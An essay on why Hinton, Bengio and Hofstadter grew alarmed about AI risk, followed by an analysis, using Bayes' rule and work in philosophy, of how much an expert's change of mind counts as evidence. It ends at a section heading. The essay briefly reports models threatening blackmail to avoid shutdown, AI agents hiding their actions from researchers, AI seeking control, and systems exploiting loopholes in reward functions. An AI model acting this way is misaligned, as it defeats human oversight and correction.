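# What it shows when leading AI researchers change their minds about AI risk

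## What Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter changed their minds about

AI risk here means the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. For most of the next seventy years, the people who built AI systems gave the idea little thought, largely because they had long timelines. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will match or exceed people at most mental tasks. A researcher who expects that to take a century can agree with Turing and still carry on working as usual.

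In the first half of 2023, three celebrated researchers said publicly that they had become much more worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, has worked since the 1970s on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, showed in 2003 that such networks could learn the patterns of human language by predicting the next word, the idea behind ChatGPT and other large language models. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about minds, music and mathematics, drew many young people into AI. He did not build neural networks himself and spent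 years explaining why he thought little of them.

Reversals like these attract attention because most people cannot judge the technical case themselves and look to those who can. What an outsider should conclude from them depends on what each man revised and when, and the headlines make both unclear. A change of mind is a considered revision of one's own earlier judgement. It is different from stating publicly a view one already held privately, though outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart.

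### Hinton's record, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Hinton was already worried about what would happen once machines became smarter than people, but he thought this was decades away. He told *The New Yorker* that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He also suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070, 55 years later. This fits his later account that he had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years off or even further.

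At the end of May 2023, an interviewer from the New Statesman put both remarks to Hinton and asked why they had not been cause enough for alarm at the time. Hinton answered that things due to happen in his children's lifetime matter much more to people than things that are not. He said he had always thought AI would catch up with the brain, but had not expected it to overtake the brain so quickly. "It's become urgent," he said. His answer means that some of his new worry came from the danger moving closer, without any change in his view of how bad it would be.

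Hinton did not always describe the shift that way. In The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023), from an interview at the start of May, he said that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", and that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were simply better than the machines he was building. At a lecture in Cambridge later that month, he said he had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence, and had "suddenly changed my mind" a few months earlier. His accounts do not quite agree on whether he had always expected machines to catch up and only revised the date, or had thought they could never surpass people. The 2015 remarks fit the first version better, since there is little reason to worry about controlling something that can never exceed you. He probably held both views and had no need to reconcile them while he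 thought the date was beyond 2070.

In February 2023 Hinton emailed a Toronto colleague, Roger Grosse, that he was concerned about the rate of progress and thought there was "a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years". On 31 March he resigned from Google, where he had worked for a decade, partly so that he could speak freely. *The New York Times* broke the news at the start of May, which is why most accounts date his departure to that month. He told The Spectator that he now expected machines smarter than people "not in a hundred years and not in 50 years", but in perhaps 20 years or perhaps five. When the interviewer pressed him for the odds that AI would wipe out billions of people, he first declined to give a number, then offered 50%. He was using the number to express ignorance rather than to make a forecast, based on what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, that someone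 who faces two alternatives and understands very little about either should say 50%.

By the autumn of 2026 Hinton was saying these things to legislators. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. Hinton called the warning sensible on Australian radio, in remarks that Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported two days later. Most experts, Hinton said, now expected systems beyond human intelligence within a decade. Nobody knew whether people could keep such systems under control, and until somebody did it would be foolish to build them. On the size of the risk he was vaguer than he had been in 2023, and deliberately so. People were estimating it by instinct, he said, and the honest range ran from somewhere well above 1% to somewhere well below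 99%. (At other times he has given narrower figures, some of which he had adjusted for what his colleagues think.)

On 16 September Hinton addressed a briefing for senators led by Bernie Sanders of Vermont. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) presented the appearance as part of his joining the call to slow down. Afterwards he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example he gave *The Atlantic* a week later of how things could go wrong without any villain. Someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton drew only limited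 comfort from the second case, because he thinks present systems care chiefly about achieving whatever goal they have, and human well-being is not that goal. He also thinks that even a benevolent system, if it were much smarter than people, would often take control from them simply because that is how to get things done.

Hinton made two more statements in November. He told *The Guardian* that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. In the same interview he rejected the label "doomer" and said his gut feeling was that people were still in control. Then on 20 November, Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton, asked directly whether AI might exterminate mankind, thought there was "a significant chance of that".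 Hinton also thought the field was close to systems that could develop their own successors without human help.

Those last words are the same ones he used to The Spectator three and a half years earlier. On the central question, Hinton's view in late 2026 is about the same as it was in May 2023. His views on history and politics did change. In 2023 he said that he had no real regrets, that working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time", and that there was no chance whatsoever of a pause. By the end of 2026 he was wondering aloud whether the technology should exist, backing a slowdown, and arguing for a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He changed his mind about AI itself once, over a few months around the start of 2023.

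### His argument about digital and biological intelligence

What persuaded Hinton was a comparison between two ways of storing and passing on knowledge. It goes in steps, some much firmer than others.

The human brain stores knowledge in the strengths of its about 100 trillion connections, using about 30 watts of power. Each person's connection strengths work only in their own brain, so people cannot transfer them directly. A physicist who wants a friend to understand quantum mechanics has to explain it, and the friend has to rebuild the knowledge slowly. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton used this example at a conference in May 2023 and called the process long and painful.

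A digital model also keeps its knowledge in connection strengths, but these are exact numbers in a computer's memory, and any other machine with the same numbers will behave the same way. Developers can therefore run thousands of identical copies at once, show each one different material, and update all of them with what each has learned. The knowledge also survives the loss of the hardware, since anyone who has kept the numbers can load them onto a new machine. Hinton accepts that digital models use far more energy, but he had undervalued their ability to share knowledge.

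The gap in speed between computers and human speech is enormous. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio discusses this argument from Hinton's Cambridge lecture and adds that human speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that rate, conveying one bit for each of a trillion connections, about the number Hinton attributes to the model behind ChatGPT, would take roughly 800 years of nonstop speech. This calculation exaggerates the gap somewhat, because people can use their shared knowledge to convey more in a sentence than its bits alone. Still, no plausible correction closes a gap of that size. This step of the argument describes how computers work, and critics would do better to challenge a different step.

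Hinton helped to establish backpropagation, the method by which nearly all modern neural networks learn, in a 1986 paper in *Nature*. After the network produces an answer, the program compares it with the right one and works backwards through the layers to find whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would have reduced the error. It adjusts the connections accordingly and repeats this an immense number of times. For decades Hinton assumed that the brain must use something better, since evolution had had so long to refine it. He now suspects the reverse. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that he puts the connections in ChatGPT's underlying technology at between 500 billion and a trillion, around a hundredth of the brain's, but reckons that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, knows hundreds of times more than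 any one person. If both figures are anywhere near right, the machine stores at least ten thousand times as much knowledge in each connection. Even if only ten trillion of the brain's connections store knowledge, which is Hinton's own lower estimate, the advantage is still in the thousands. He therefore suggests that backpropagation may be a "much better learning algorithm" than ours.

This is the contestable part. Nobody has a unit for how much a person knows, and Hinton said the model knew "hundreds" of times more in one interview and a thousand times more in another the same month. The model may also know more because it was trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, which would leave open which learning rule does better with the same experience. Children pick up a language from a tiny fraction of the words. Hinton's answer is that a model like GPT-4, once trained,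 learns new things very quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a schoolchild would. That is a fair reply about trained models, but it does not show that the training itself was efficient.

Hinton also told The Spectator he was shocked that PaLM, a large language model from Google, could explain why a joke was funny. On the old view, a program that merely strings together likely words should fail at this, because explaining a joke takes some grasp of what the listener expected and how the punchline upset that expectation. He took PaLM's success as a sign that these systems understand what they are saying. Michael Luck, who directs an AI institute at King's College London, told the New Statesman that a chatbot's sentences lack the meaning behind human ones and amount to "a manipulation of text". LeCun also thinks something big is missing. The disagreement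 is partly about the word "understand", and it matters less for the danger than it seems to, since a system that reliably behaves as if it understood would be just as able to outwit people.

From these steps Hinton concluded that digital intelligence "might just be a much better form of intelligence", and that if so it would replace human intelligence. A better intelligence is not necessarily hostile, so the claim about replacement needs its own argument. Hinton argues that a system that acts in the world has to break large tasks into smaller aims to be useful. More control helps with almost any aim, so a capable system will tend to seek control whatever its task. A baby learns the value of control by dropping a spoon to make its mother pick it up. Hinton adds that such a system will have learned manipulation from everything people have written, and that if several exist, the one that makes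 the most copies of itself will win out, whether or not it is kind to people. This argument doesn't depend on backpropagation or PaLM, and it resembles the doubt about control that Hinton had already voiced in 2015.

### Bengio: from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years

In a 2017 TED talk, Bengio asked the audience to set aside their fears, because machines were "still very, very far" from mastering the world as even a two-year-old does. He already worried about discrimination and autonomous weapons, and he helped to produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI systems whose aims differ from ours could escape human control. By his own account, Bengio followed the reasoning but went on as before, because he thought human-level AI was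 "decades to centuries away" and society would benefit from AI until then.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. The program had largely mastered language, and he told the New Statesman in June 2023 that he had thought machines were decades away from passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Bengio signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the development of anything more powerful.

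Bengio gives two reasons for shortening his timeline. For years he had argued in print that neural networks lacked the ingredients for slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better than its predecessor, and as far as he could tell its makers had added no new principle, only more computing power and more or better data. So scale had produced part of what he had expected to require an invention. The second reason was his own research. He had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that he thought might close the rest of the gap. If scale alone did this much, and he already had a fair idea of what was missing, a timeline of centuries no longer made sense to him. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

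Counting from 2023, Bengio's new estimate of 5 to 20 years puts 90% of the probability between 2028 and 2043 and leaves 10% for everything earlier, later or never. His old range began at "decades", roughly where the new one ends, so the two hardly overlap. It is less clear what the estimate is for. Bengio's own text refers to human-level AI, but a Time profile in September 2023 gave the same 5 to 20 years, for him and for Hinton, as the time until AI outperforms humans at all tasks, which sounds like a much higher bar. For Bengio the difference is small. He accepts Hinton's point about shared learning and concludes that a machine working on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically become superhuman, because it would also have a computer's speed and bandwidth.

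During that winter and spring, Bengio also came to think that people with bad intentions could cheaply turn a harmless-looking language model to harmful ends, and that a few additions could make one into an agent acting on its own over the internet. He read more of the research on AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, a conclusion he calls critically important. Russell's book had not brought him to this view in 2019, and he says this was because he had not taken in emotionally what the argument meant. There is also a less personal reason in his text. While human-level AI seemed remote, he and his colleagues imagined that it would be very different from current methods, and nobody can design safety measures for a machine without knowing how it will be built. Once the likely design was a larger version of an existing model, he could ask how to control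 it, and he found that nobody knew how.

### Hofstadter: from hundreds of years to "soon"

Hofstadter regarded the brain as a physical object that a computer could in principle simulate, and he argued against philosophers who denied this. But he thought machine intelligence was hundreds of years away. He later recalled that in the 1970s there was "no danger on the horizon", because he saw no chance of human-level AI arriving in his lifetime or his children's.

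Hofstadter's confidence had been weakening for a long time. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that no program would beat every human at chess unless it were generally intelligent, but in 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could only play chess, defeated the world champion. A program called EMI composed mazurkas in the style of Chopin. When Hofstadter lectured at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played one of its pieces and a genuine Chopin piece, and many of the faculty mistook the imitation for the original. In 1999 and 2000 he organised symposia on the prospect of superintelligent machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, writes in a 2019 book that he told Google engineers at a meeting in May 2014 that he was terrified. His published writing on neural networks nevertheless stayed dismissive until the early 2020s.

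In a podcast interview that appeared on 29 June 2023, Hofstadter said that his core beliefs were collapsing. He thought practically every day about the possibility that AI might diminish humanity and become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". Two weeks later he told the columnist David Brooks that ChatGPT was doing things he would never have imagined it could. Hofstadter regards thinking as finding the essence of a situation by analogy, and he said that such programs could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time.

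Hofstadter gave a technical reason for his surprise. He had built his theory of mind on loops, systems that turn back on themselves and so come to represent themselves. A large language model is feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through it in one direction, from input to output, and he had not believed that deep thinking could come out of such a system. His surprise is a little overdone, because the model produces one word at a time and reads its own output before producing the next, which is a kind of loop. But that loop is narrow compared with anything he had in mind, so his theory's prediction still looked false.

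It is hard to say how much Hofstadter changed his mind. He had been afraid for at least nine years, and part of what was new in 2023 was that he said so to the public. But he had also come to believe forecasts that machines would shortly overtake people, which in 2014 had frightened him even though he was "very skeptical" of them. He was unsure when it would happen. In the podcast interview he said "soon", and explained that part of him took this to mean five years, part of him 20, and part of him had no idea. Those numbers happen to match the ends of Bengio's range, but Hofstadter gave no confidence level and committed himself to neither.

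Hofstadter also fears something different from what Hinton and Bengio fear. In 2014 he was horrified by the thought that a small chip could reproduce Chopin, and that what he most valued in people would turn out to be a bag of tricks. By 2023 he feared that humanity would be eclipsed. He said it was not clear that the machines would actually destroy anyone, only that this was "certainly conceivable". He would consider it a calamity if people survived and kept their political institutions but felt like relics. That outcome might not count as AI risk at all under the definition Hinton and Bengio have in mind.

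### Two factors in AI risk

Splitting the risk into two factors makes these differences easier to see. Take a period of 30 years. The first factor is the chance that AI surpasses people within it. The second is the chance of catastrophe if that happens. Multiplying them gives the risk over the period:

chance of catastrophe = chance that AI surpasses people × chance of catastrophe if it does

A shorter timeline alone can raise a researcher's estimate of the risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hypothetical researcher who sees a 25% chance that AI surpasses people within 30 years, and puts the second factor at 20%, estimates the risk at 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%. If a startling new model leads the researcher to raise the first factor to 90%, the estimate becomes 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%. It has more than tripled, though the researcher has learned nothing about whether people can control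 such machines.

The split leaves out catastrophes that people could cause with AI that hasn't surpassed them, for instance by using it to design a virus. Bengio worries about such catastrophes too. The factors can also move together. A shorter timeline leaves less time to work out how to control the machines, so it ought to raise the second factor somewhat. If the researcher in the example went from 20% to 30% for that reason, the risk would be 27%.

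| | Timeline before | Timeline from 2023 | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2070 or later (said in 2015) | 5 to 20 years | Raised sharply | Already gloomy in 2015; no clear change |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | Raised sharply | Raised, after reading on AI safety |
| Hofstadter | Hundreds of years | "Soon": perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20, with no commitment to either | Raised sharply | Left open |

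All three men revised their view of the first factor, but only Bengio clearly revised his view of the second. Hinton's position on the second is the hardest to determine. In 2015 he doubted that the less intelligent could control the more intelligent. In 2023 he told the New Statesman that his intuition was "we're toast", but added that he was not confident about any of his conclusions. That may be a stronger view or only stronger wording. He had no need to form a careful opinion while he thought the problem was one for the 2070s.

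The first factor is also closer to their expertise. Hinton and Bengio have spent their careers studying what neural networks can and cannot learn, and whether they will keep improving. Hofstadter knows a great deal about what human thought involves, and so about what a machine would have to match, but much less about how these machines work. Even Hinton and Bengio can know how a network learns without knowing what one will do in 2035, and both had misjudged the pace of their own field by decades.

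Researchers' technical expertise covers only part of the second factor. Bengio was drawing on long experience when he told the New Statesman that in deep learning it is very hard to write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training, that says exactly what its author wants, and that the system generally finds loopholes. But whether such a flaw ends in catastrophe also depends on things that a career in machine learning does little to prepare someone to judge: how much power companies hand to their systems, whether governments act in time, whether rival states can agree to hold back, and how people respond to the first serious accidents.

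By 2026 Hinton could cite more than intuition on the technical part. He pointed to safety tests in which models had threatened blackmail to avoid being switched off, and to a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took part, and by his account they worked out how to cooperate and then hid what they had done from the researchers. Unlike PaLM's explanation of a joke, these observations bear on whether people can keep control, but they came three years after he changed his mind.

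## When an expert's change of mind is evidence

People who hear that Hinton fears AI usually also hear that he didn't use to. His present opinion would carry some weight even if he had held it since the 1970s, because he knows so much about neural networks. His change of mind is a separate piece of information, which might add to that weight, reduce it or make no difference. Some simple arithmetic helps to show which.

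### Weighing a change with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much a new observation should change a person's credence, the probability they assign to a claim. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds.

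An invented example shows how much a change of mind could mean. An outsider gives 10% credence to the claim that AI risk is high, and then an expert who had been calm becomes alarmed. There is a 20% chance that evidence would have alarmed this expert by now if the risk is high, and a 2% chance that misleading evidence would have done so if the risk is low. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 2, or 10, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9 and the outsider's credence rises to about 53%.

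A jump this large depends on the assumption that only evidence about the risk can alarm an expert. An expert might also become alarmed after an unsettling evening with a chatbot, or because their friends were already worried. Suppose that such causes, which are unrelated to how dangerous AI is, would produce the same change 20% of the time whether the risk is high or low. The expert then stays calm only if neither the evidence nor the unrelated causes move them. If the risk is high, this happens with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so the chance of a change is 36%. If the risk is low, it happens with probability 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784, so the chance of a change is about 22%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.7, and the outsider's credence rises only to about 16%.

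Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 1,000 situations like this one, of which 100 involve a high risk and 900 a low one.

| What can move the expert | Experts who change, risk high (100 cases) | Experts who change, risk low (900 cases) | Credence that the risk is high after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 20 | 18 | 20 of 38, or 53% |
| Evidence or an unrelated cause | 36 | 194 | 36 of 230, or 16% |

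Unrelated causes weaken the evidence this much because there are so many low-risk cases in which they can alarm an expert. Even if they alarmed only 5% of experts, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.5 and the credence about 28%. The most important number is therefore how often a researcher in Hinton's or Bengio's position would have become alarmed if AI were safe, and no profile of either man contains it. An expert's skill helps to keep the 2% small, since a good judge is less likely to fall for misleading evidence, but it does not make alarm from unrelated causes any rarer.

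A 53% credence that the risk is high is different from a 53% chance of catastrophe. If "high" means a 20% chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1%, the outsider's estimate of that chance started at about 3%. After the expert's change of mind, it rises to 11% if only evidence changes experts' minds, or to 4% if unrelated causes can change them too.

### What the expert's history adds

The same method shows why an expert's change of mind can be stronger evidence than the expert's current opinion alone. Suppose that 30% of experts are so prone to worry that they would be alarmed about AI whatever the evidence, and that the other 70% respond to evidence as in the example. If we know only that an expert is alarmed today, the expert could belong to either group. The probability of alarm is then 44% if the risk is high and 31% if it is low, a ratio of 1.4. If we also know that the expert was calm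 at first, the expert is not one of the 30%, and the ratio goes back to 10.

So the history can matter a great deal. But when the unrelated causes are put back into the calculation, the two ratios are 1.2 and 1.7, and knowing the expert's past helps only a little. It shows that the person did not start out alarmed, but it can't show why they became alarmed. For Hofstadter, even the first point is doubtful, because he had been frightened since at least 2014 and was calm mainly in his published writing.

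### Woodard's case for taking a change seriously

Philosophers have written a lot about how to respond when an equally capable person disagrees, but surprisingly little about cases where that person used to agree. In *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, Woodard (2025) asks why learning that someone else has changed their mind should make any difference to what a person believes, given that they have heard no new argument.

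Woodard begins with two versions of one dispute. Alex thinks that pragmatism is a fruitful approach to philosophy, and Brisa thinks it is not. The disagreement is static if both have always held these views, and dynamic if Alex used to share Brisa's view and then gave it up. Woodard holds that Brisa has more reason to reconsider in the dynamic case, other things being equal, even though Alex believes the same thing in both. She admits that this is an appeal to intuition, which the rest of her argument has to support.

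Woodard's next premise, which follows the philosopher Annette Baier, is that second thoughts count as a change of mind only if they correct a fault in an earlier judgement. Someone who loses a belief after a bump on the head has not changed their mind. A person who really reconsiders usually weighs all the old considerations and some new ones, so the new judgement tends to be better. Woodard cites a 2022 review of experiments, in which Stone and colleagues found that changes of mind often make people do better at a task because they correct their first mistakes. This supports the general tendency, but the people in those experiments were not forecasting what a technology would do decades later.

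Woodard infers from this that someone who has changed their mind is plausibly a better judge in certain respects. They have probably spent more time on the question, and they have shown that they aren't just keeping the view they grew up with. She treats this as a presumption that other facts can override. For example, Brisa might know more than Alex or reason better, and then his change of mind would not outweigh her advantages.

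The presumption is stronger when the two people started from the same view. When a stranger disagrees with Brisa, she can suppose that they never understood her reasons, or that they weigh the same evidence differently and just as rationally. Neither explanation fits Alex well, because he once found her reasons convincing. A comment under a much older blog post on the same subject applies this to founders of theories. Supporters of a theory like to say that its critics don't understand it, but they can hardly say that of its inventor. Hinton has not disowned neural networks, but for similar reasons nobody can dismiss his alarm by saying he doesn't know how they work.

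Woodard concludes that learning of Alex's change gives Brisa three things, though no new first-order evidence, meaning facts and arguments that bear directly on the question. The first is higher-order evidence, which is information about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. Here it suggests that Alex may have judged it better than she did. The second is a reason to look into the question again, and the third is a sign that there is evidence she hasn't seen, since something must have changed his mind. Woodard thinks the right response is usually to investigate, and doesn't think Brisa should simply adopt Alex's view.

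Unlike Brisa, most people who read about Hinton in 2023 had no opinion of their own. The researchers in Brisa's position are those, such as LeCun, who shared much of Hinton's and Bengio's outlook but were not swayed by the same models. Outsiders who were calm about AI were more often relying on someone else's judgment. Someone who relaxed about AI only because of Bengio's 2017 TED talk should now be less confident that the risk is low, even if they give no weight to his new arguments, because he has withdrawn their one reason for calm. An expert's change of mind can also alert outsiders to further evidence and show them where to look. Bengio's change pointed to GPT-4's improved reasoning, which other experts could then examine for themselves.

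### When to discount a change

Most people learn of a famous scientist's change of mind from a newspaper. Woodard thinks such distant cases can still be evidence, but that it is harder to tell whether the change was real, what caused it and how much weight it deserves. Her model cases are the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Philip Kitcher, who both dismissed pragmatism and later championed it. Kitcher once thought pragmatists were "well-intentioned but benighted" but later ranked their work alongside Kant's. Both men had reputations for care, explained their changes of mind at length and had nothing to gain from inventing them. Pragmatism was also probably out of fashion when they took it up.

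Some reported changes of mind never happened. Sometimes it becomes safer to voice a view, and people start saying publicly what they had long believed. Others announce a new view because they need to. Woodard gives the example of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines who declared his support for the polio vaccine as his confirmation hearings approached in 2025. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all left dated statements from before 2023, which confirm that their timelines shortened, so outsiders need not rely on the researchers' memories.

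Another of Woodard's conditions, which comes from Baier, is that a person has to have made up their mind before they can change it. The writer Ian Leslie thought he had changed his mind about a decision until he realised that he had never properly opposed it, and had only disliked a story about it and the people telling the story. Bengio's shorter timeline was a full reversal, because it went against what he had argued in print for years. But neither he nor Hinton had worked out a firm view before 2023 on whether people could control such machines. What they said about control that year was closer to a first considered opinion than a second one, so it gets less of the credit that Woodard gives to reconsideration.

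Even a sincere person may be wrong about why they changed their mind. Psychologists have found that people often make up respectable reasons for a change that had an emotional or social cause. Woodard quotes the novelist Julian Barnes's observation that we "always believe that changing our mind is an improvement". But she does not dismiss every change that began with a feeling. An emotional experience can also make someone notice a good reason they had overlooked, much as Bengio describes his own case. The problem with salience, the vividness of a possibility regardless of its probability, is telling these two cases apart, and Woodard does not resolve it.

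She also gives more weight to a change that required some sacrifice, and to several changes that came about independently. Expertise counts most in fields with sound methods for weighing evidence, which is another reason to give more weight to what Hinton and Bengio say about the pace of progress. A change that lasts deserves more weight than one that soon reverses. Hinton's has lasted since 2023, although Woodard warns that this means less when the person would lose something by changing back. The ancient sceptic Arcesilaus made a similar point when he said that men can become eunuchs but eunuchs can't become men, to explain why pupils from other schools went over to Epicurus but no Epicurean ever left.

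### Bennington's test for expert conversions

Woodard's conditions tell a reader what to worry about. A doctoral dissertation from the University of Arkansas tries to turn such worries into a test that a novice, someone without the expert's training, could apply. Bennington (2021), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, uses "conversion" for a move from believing a claim to believing its opposite, so an expert who merely becomes unsure has not converted. The test asks whether evidence is the best explanation of the conversion, and it has four parts:

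- The expert still uses the same standards of evidence, formal methods and basic concepts as the other experts in the debate.
- The expert appears to have moved because of evidence.
- No bias seems to explain the move better.
- The expert's new view leads to successful new predictions.

Bennington calls this a rough diagnostic and gives one good case and one bad one. Georg Rheticus, a mathematician whose teacher held that the planets circle the earth, travelled to Poland in 1539 to examine Copernicus's new system and fully accepted it within four months. He used the same mathematics as his opponents and could say what had convinced him. Copernicus explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and his system formed a single model, while Ptolemy's did not. The bad case is the American scientist C. C. Little, who wrote in 1944 that it was unwise to fill the lungs repeatedly with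 tobacco smoke. He later became scientific director of the tobacco industry's research committee, and in 1960 he said he no longer believed this. In court he argued that the existence of smokers without cancer disproved a link. His salary explains the change better than any evidence does, and he was no longer using "cause" as other scientists use it.

Little's case is easy, but Rheticus's is easy only in hindsight. Bennington considers this objection and replies that Rheticus was a respected mathematician who knew Copernicus's work better than almost anyone. That shows he was competent, but plenty of competent people have converted to false theories. Successful prediction is the part of the test that could distinguish him from them, and there the dissertation overstates his record. The most famous confirmation of a new Copernican prediction came in 1610, when Galileo observed the phases of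 Venus, and Rheticus had died in 1574. A novice applying the test in 1540 could not have judged him on prediction.

A novice who applies it to Hinton and Bengio is in a similar position. Both men still share the methods and concepts of their field, and both named the evidence that changed their minds. People still dispute whether a bias explains the change better. High intelligence doesn't protect against bias. Bennington cites a 2012 study by Stanovich and colleagues in which more intelligent participants were, if anything, more inclined to see bias in others than in themselves. As for prediction, Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years doesn't begin until 2028, and by the time anyone can check a forecast of catastrophe, it will be too late to use the result.

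If a conversion passes, Bennington thinks the novice may sometimes defer to the expert, even against the consensus, which goes further than Woodard's advice to investigate. The expert must also be honest, open about their reasoning and careful about the limits of their expertise, and the novice must be conscientious in judging these things. Novices may struggle to tell whether they meet that last requirement, because careless people tend to think they are being careful. The dissertation is more useful on how novices go wrong. Some ignore a conversion that rests on good evidence. Others trust such a conversion too much and forget the experts who disagree. When a conversion rests on bad reasons, some people believe it anyway, and others decide that no expert in the field is worth hearing.

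Bennington also argues that an expert's conversion only sometimes adds to the expert's plain testimony. It can add something because a convert, having believed the opposite, knows both positions from the inside and must have met evidence strong enough to overcome the earlier view. One of the examples is the philosopher Antony Flew, who defended atheism for decades and then came to believe in God. *Religious Conversion, Transformative Experience, and Disagreement* (2018) points out, however, that conversion can transform a person so much that neither the convert nor the convert's old friends can easily tell whether the convert now judges better. It recommends relying on reasoned argument to decide.

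### The expert was wrong before

Woodard states an obvious objection herself. People who change their minds admit that they were mistaken, so why should anyone trust them now?

An expert who believed a claim and now denies it has been wrong once, but either view could be the mistake. Pointing out that he was wrong before doesn't support his old view, because the old view is what he would have been wrong about. Anyone who thinks Hinton was right in 2015 to expect nothing before 2070 has to say he is wrong today, and can't also count his 2015 view as an earlier mistake.

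The objection is stronger as a complaint about reliability. People who have misread the evidence once, as Hinton and Bengio did about timelines, may do it again. In the first example, only evidence could change the expert's mind. Suppose this record raises the chance that misleading evidence would do so from 2% to 5%. The likelihood ratio then drops from 10 to 4, and the outsider's credence after the change of mind is 31% instead of 53%. The change of mind is still evidence, but it is substantially weaker.

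How much an expert's past mistake should reduce our trust depends on the kind of mistake. Someone who changes views often deserves little attention, but Hinton and Bengio each held one position on timelines for most of their careers and gave it up once. Most of their colleagues also misjudged the pace of progress, so the mistake is no reason to trust colleagues who remained unworried over Hinton and Bengio. It does mean we should treat the new timelines with as much caution as the old ones deserved. If forecasts in this field can be off by decades, 5 to 20 years may be too short, and Bengio's 90% confidence in that range looks high.

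### Credit for good judgement reaches the old view too

In the older blog post, *Two Thoughts on Prominent Converts* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell imagines Jane, who founds a theory and later rejects it. His first thought, the usual one, is that it probably took strong reasons to overcome her attachment, because people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, especially when a theory is part of who they are. But he also thinks that if Jane could give up her own theory, she is less biased than most people, so her views deserve respect, including the ones she used to hold. Someone who had thought her theory idiotic might even find it slightly more credible after she abandoned it.

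A commenter on the post took this further and argued that if Jane's good judgement raises the probability of her old and new views by comparable amounts, the increases cancel out. The only evidence left is that she switched from one view to the other.

Jane's two judgements cancel exactly only if they are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and judges a question twice, independently, with opposite results. One judgement multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the other by 3/7, so the outsider ends up with the odds they started with. But a change of mind is rarely like that. If a doctor diagnoses flu on Monday and then, after seeing an X-ray, pneumonia on Wednesday, the second diagnosis already takes in everything the doctor knew on Monday, so a sensible patient ignores the first. If the doctor had instead looked at the same symptoms again on Wednesday, without an X-ray,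 and reached a different answer, the two diagnoses would come close to cancelling, and the patient would learn mainly that the case is hard.

How much a change of mind shows therefore depends on whether something new arrived between the two judgements. For timelines it plainly did, since neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 existed when Bengio gave his TED talk. For the danger of losing control it is less clear, because the main argument was already in the book by Russell that Bengio read in 2019. Another commenter on Chappell's post said that most of the evidence on old philosophical questions has been around for a long time, so a philosopher who switches quickly is probably overreacting to whatever is recent. The commenter conceded that this was overstated, but the objection fits the control argument better than it fits the timelines. The best reply is that by 2023 Bengio had an actual design to apply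 the old argument to.

### Published reasons and screening off

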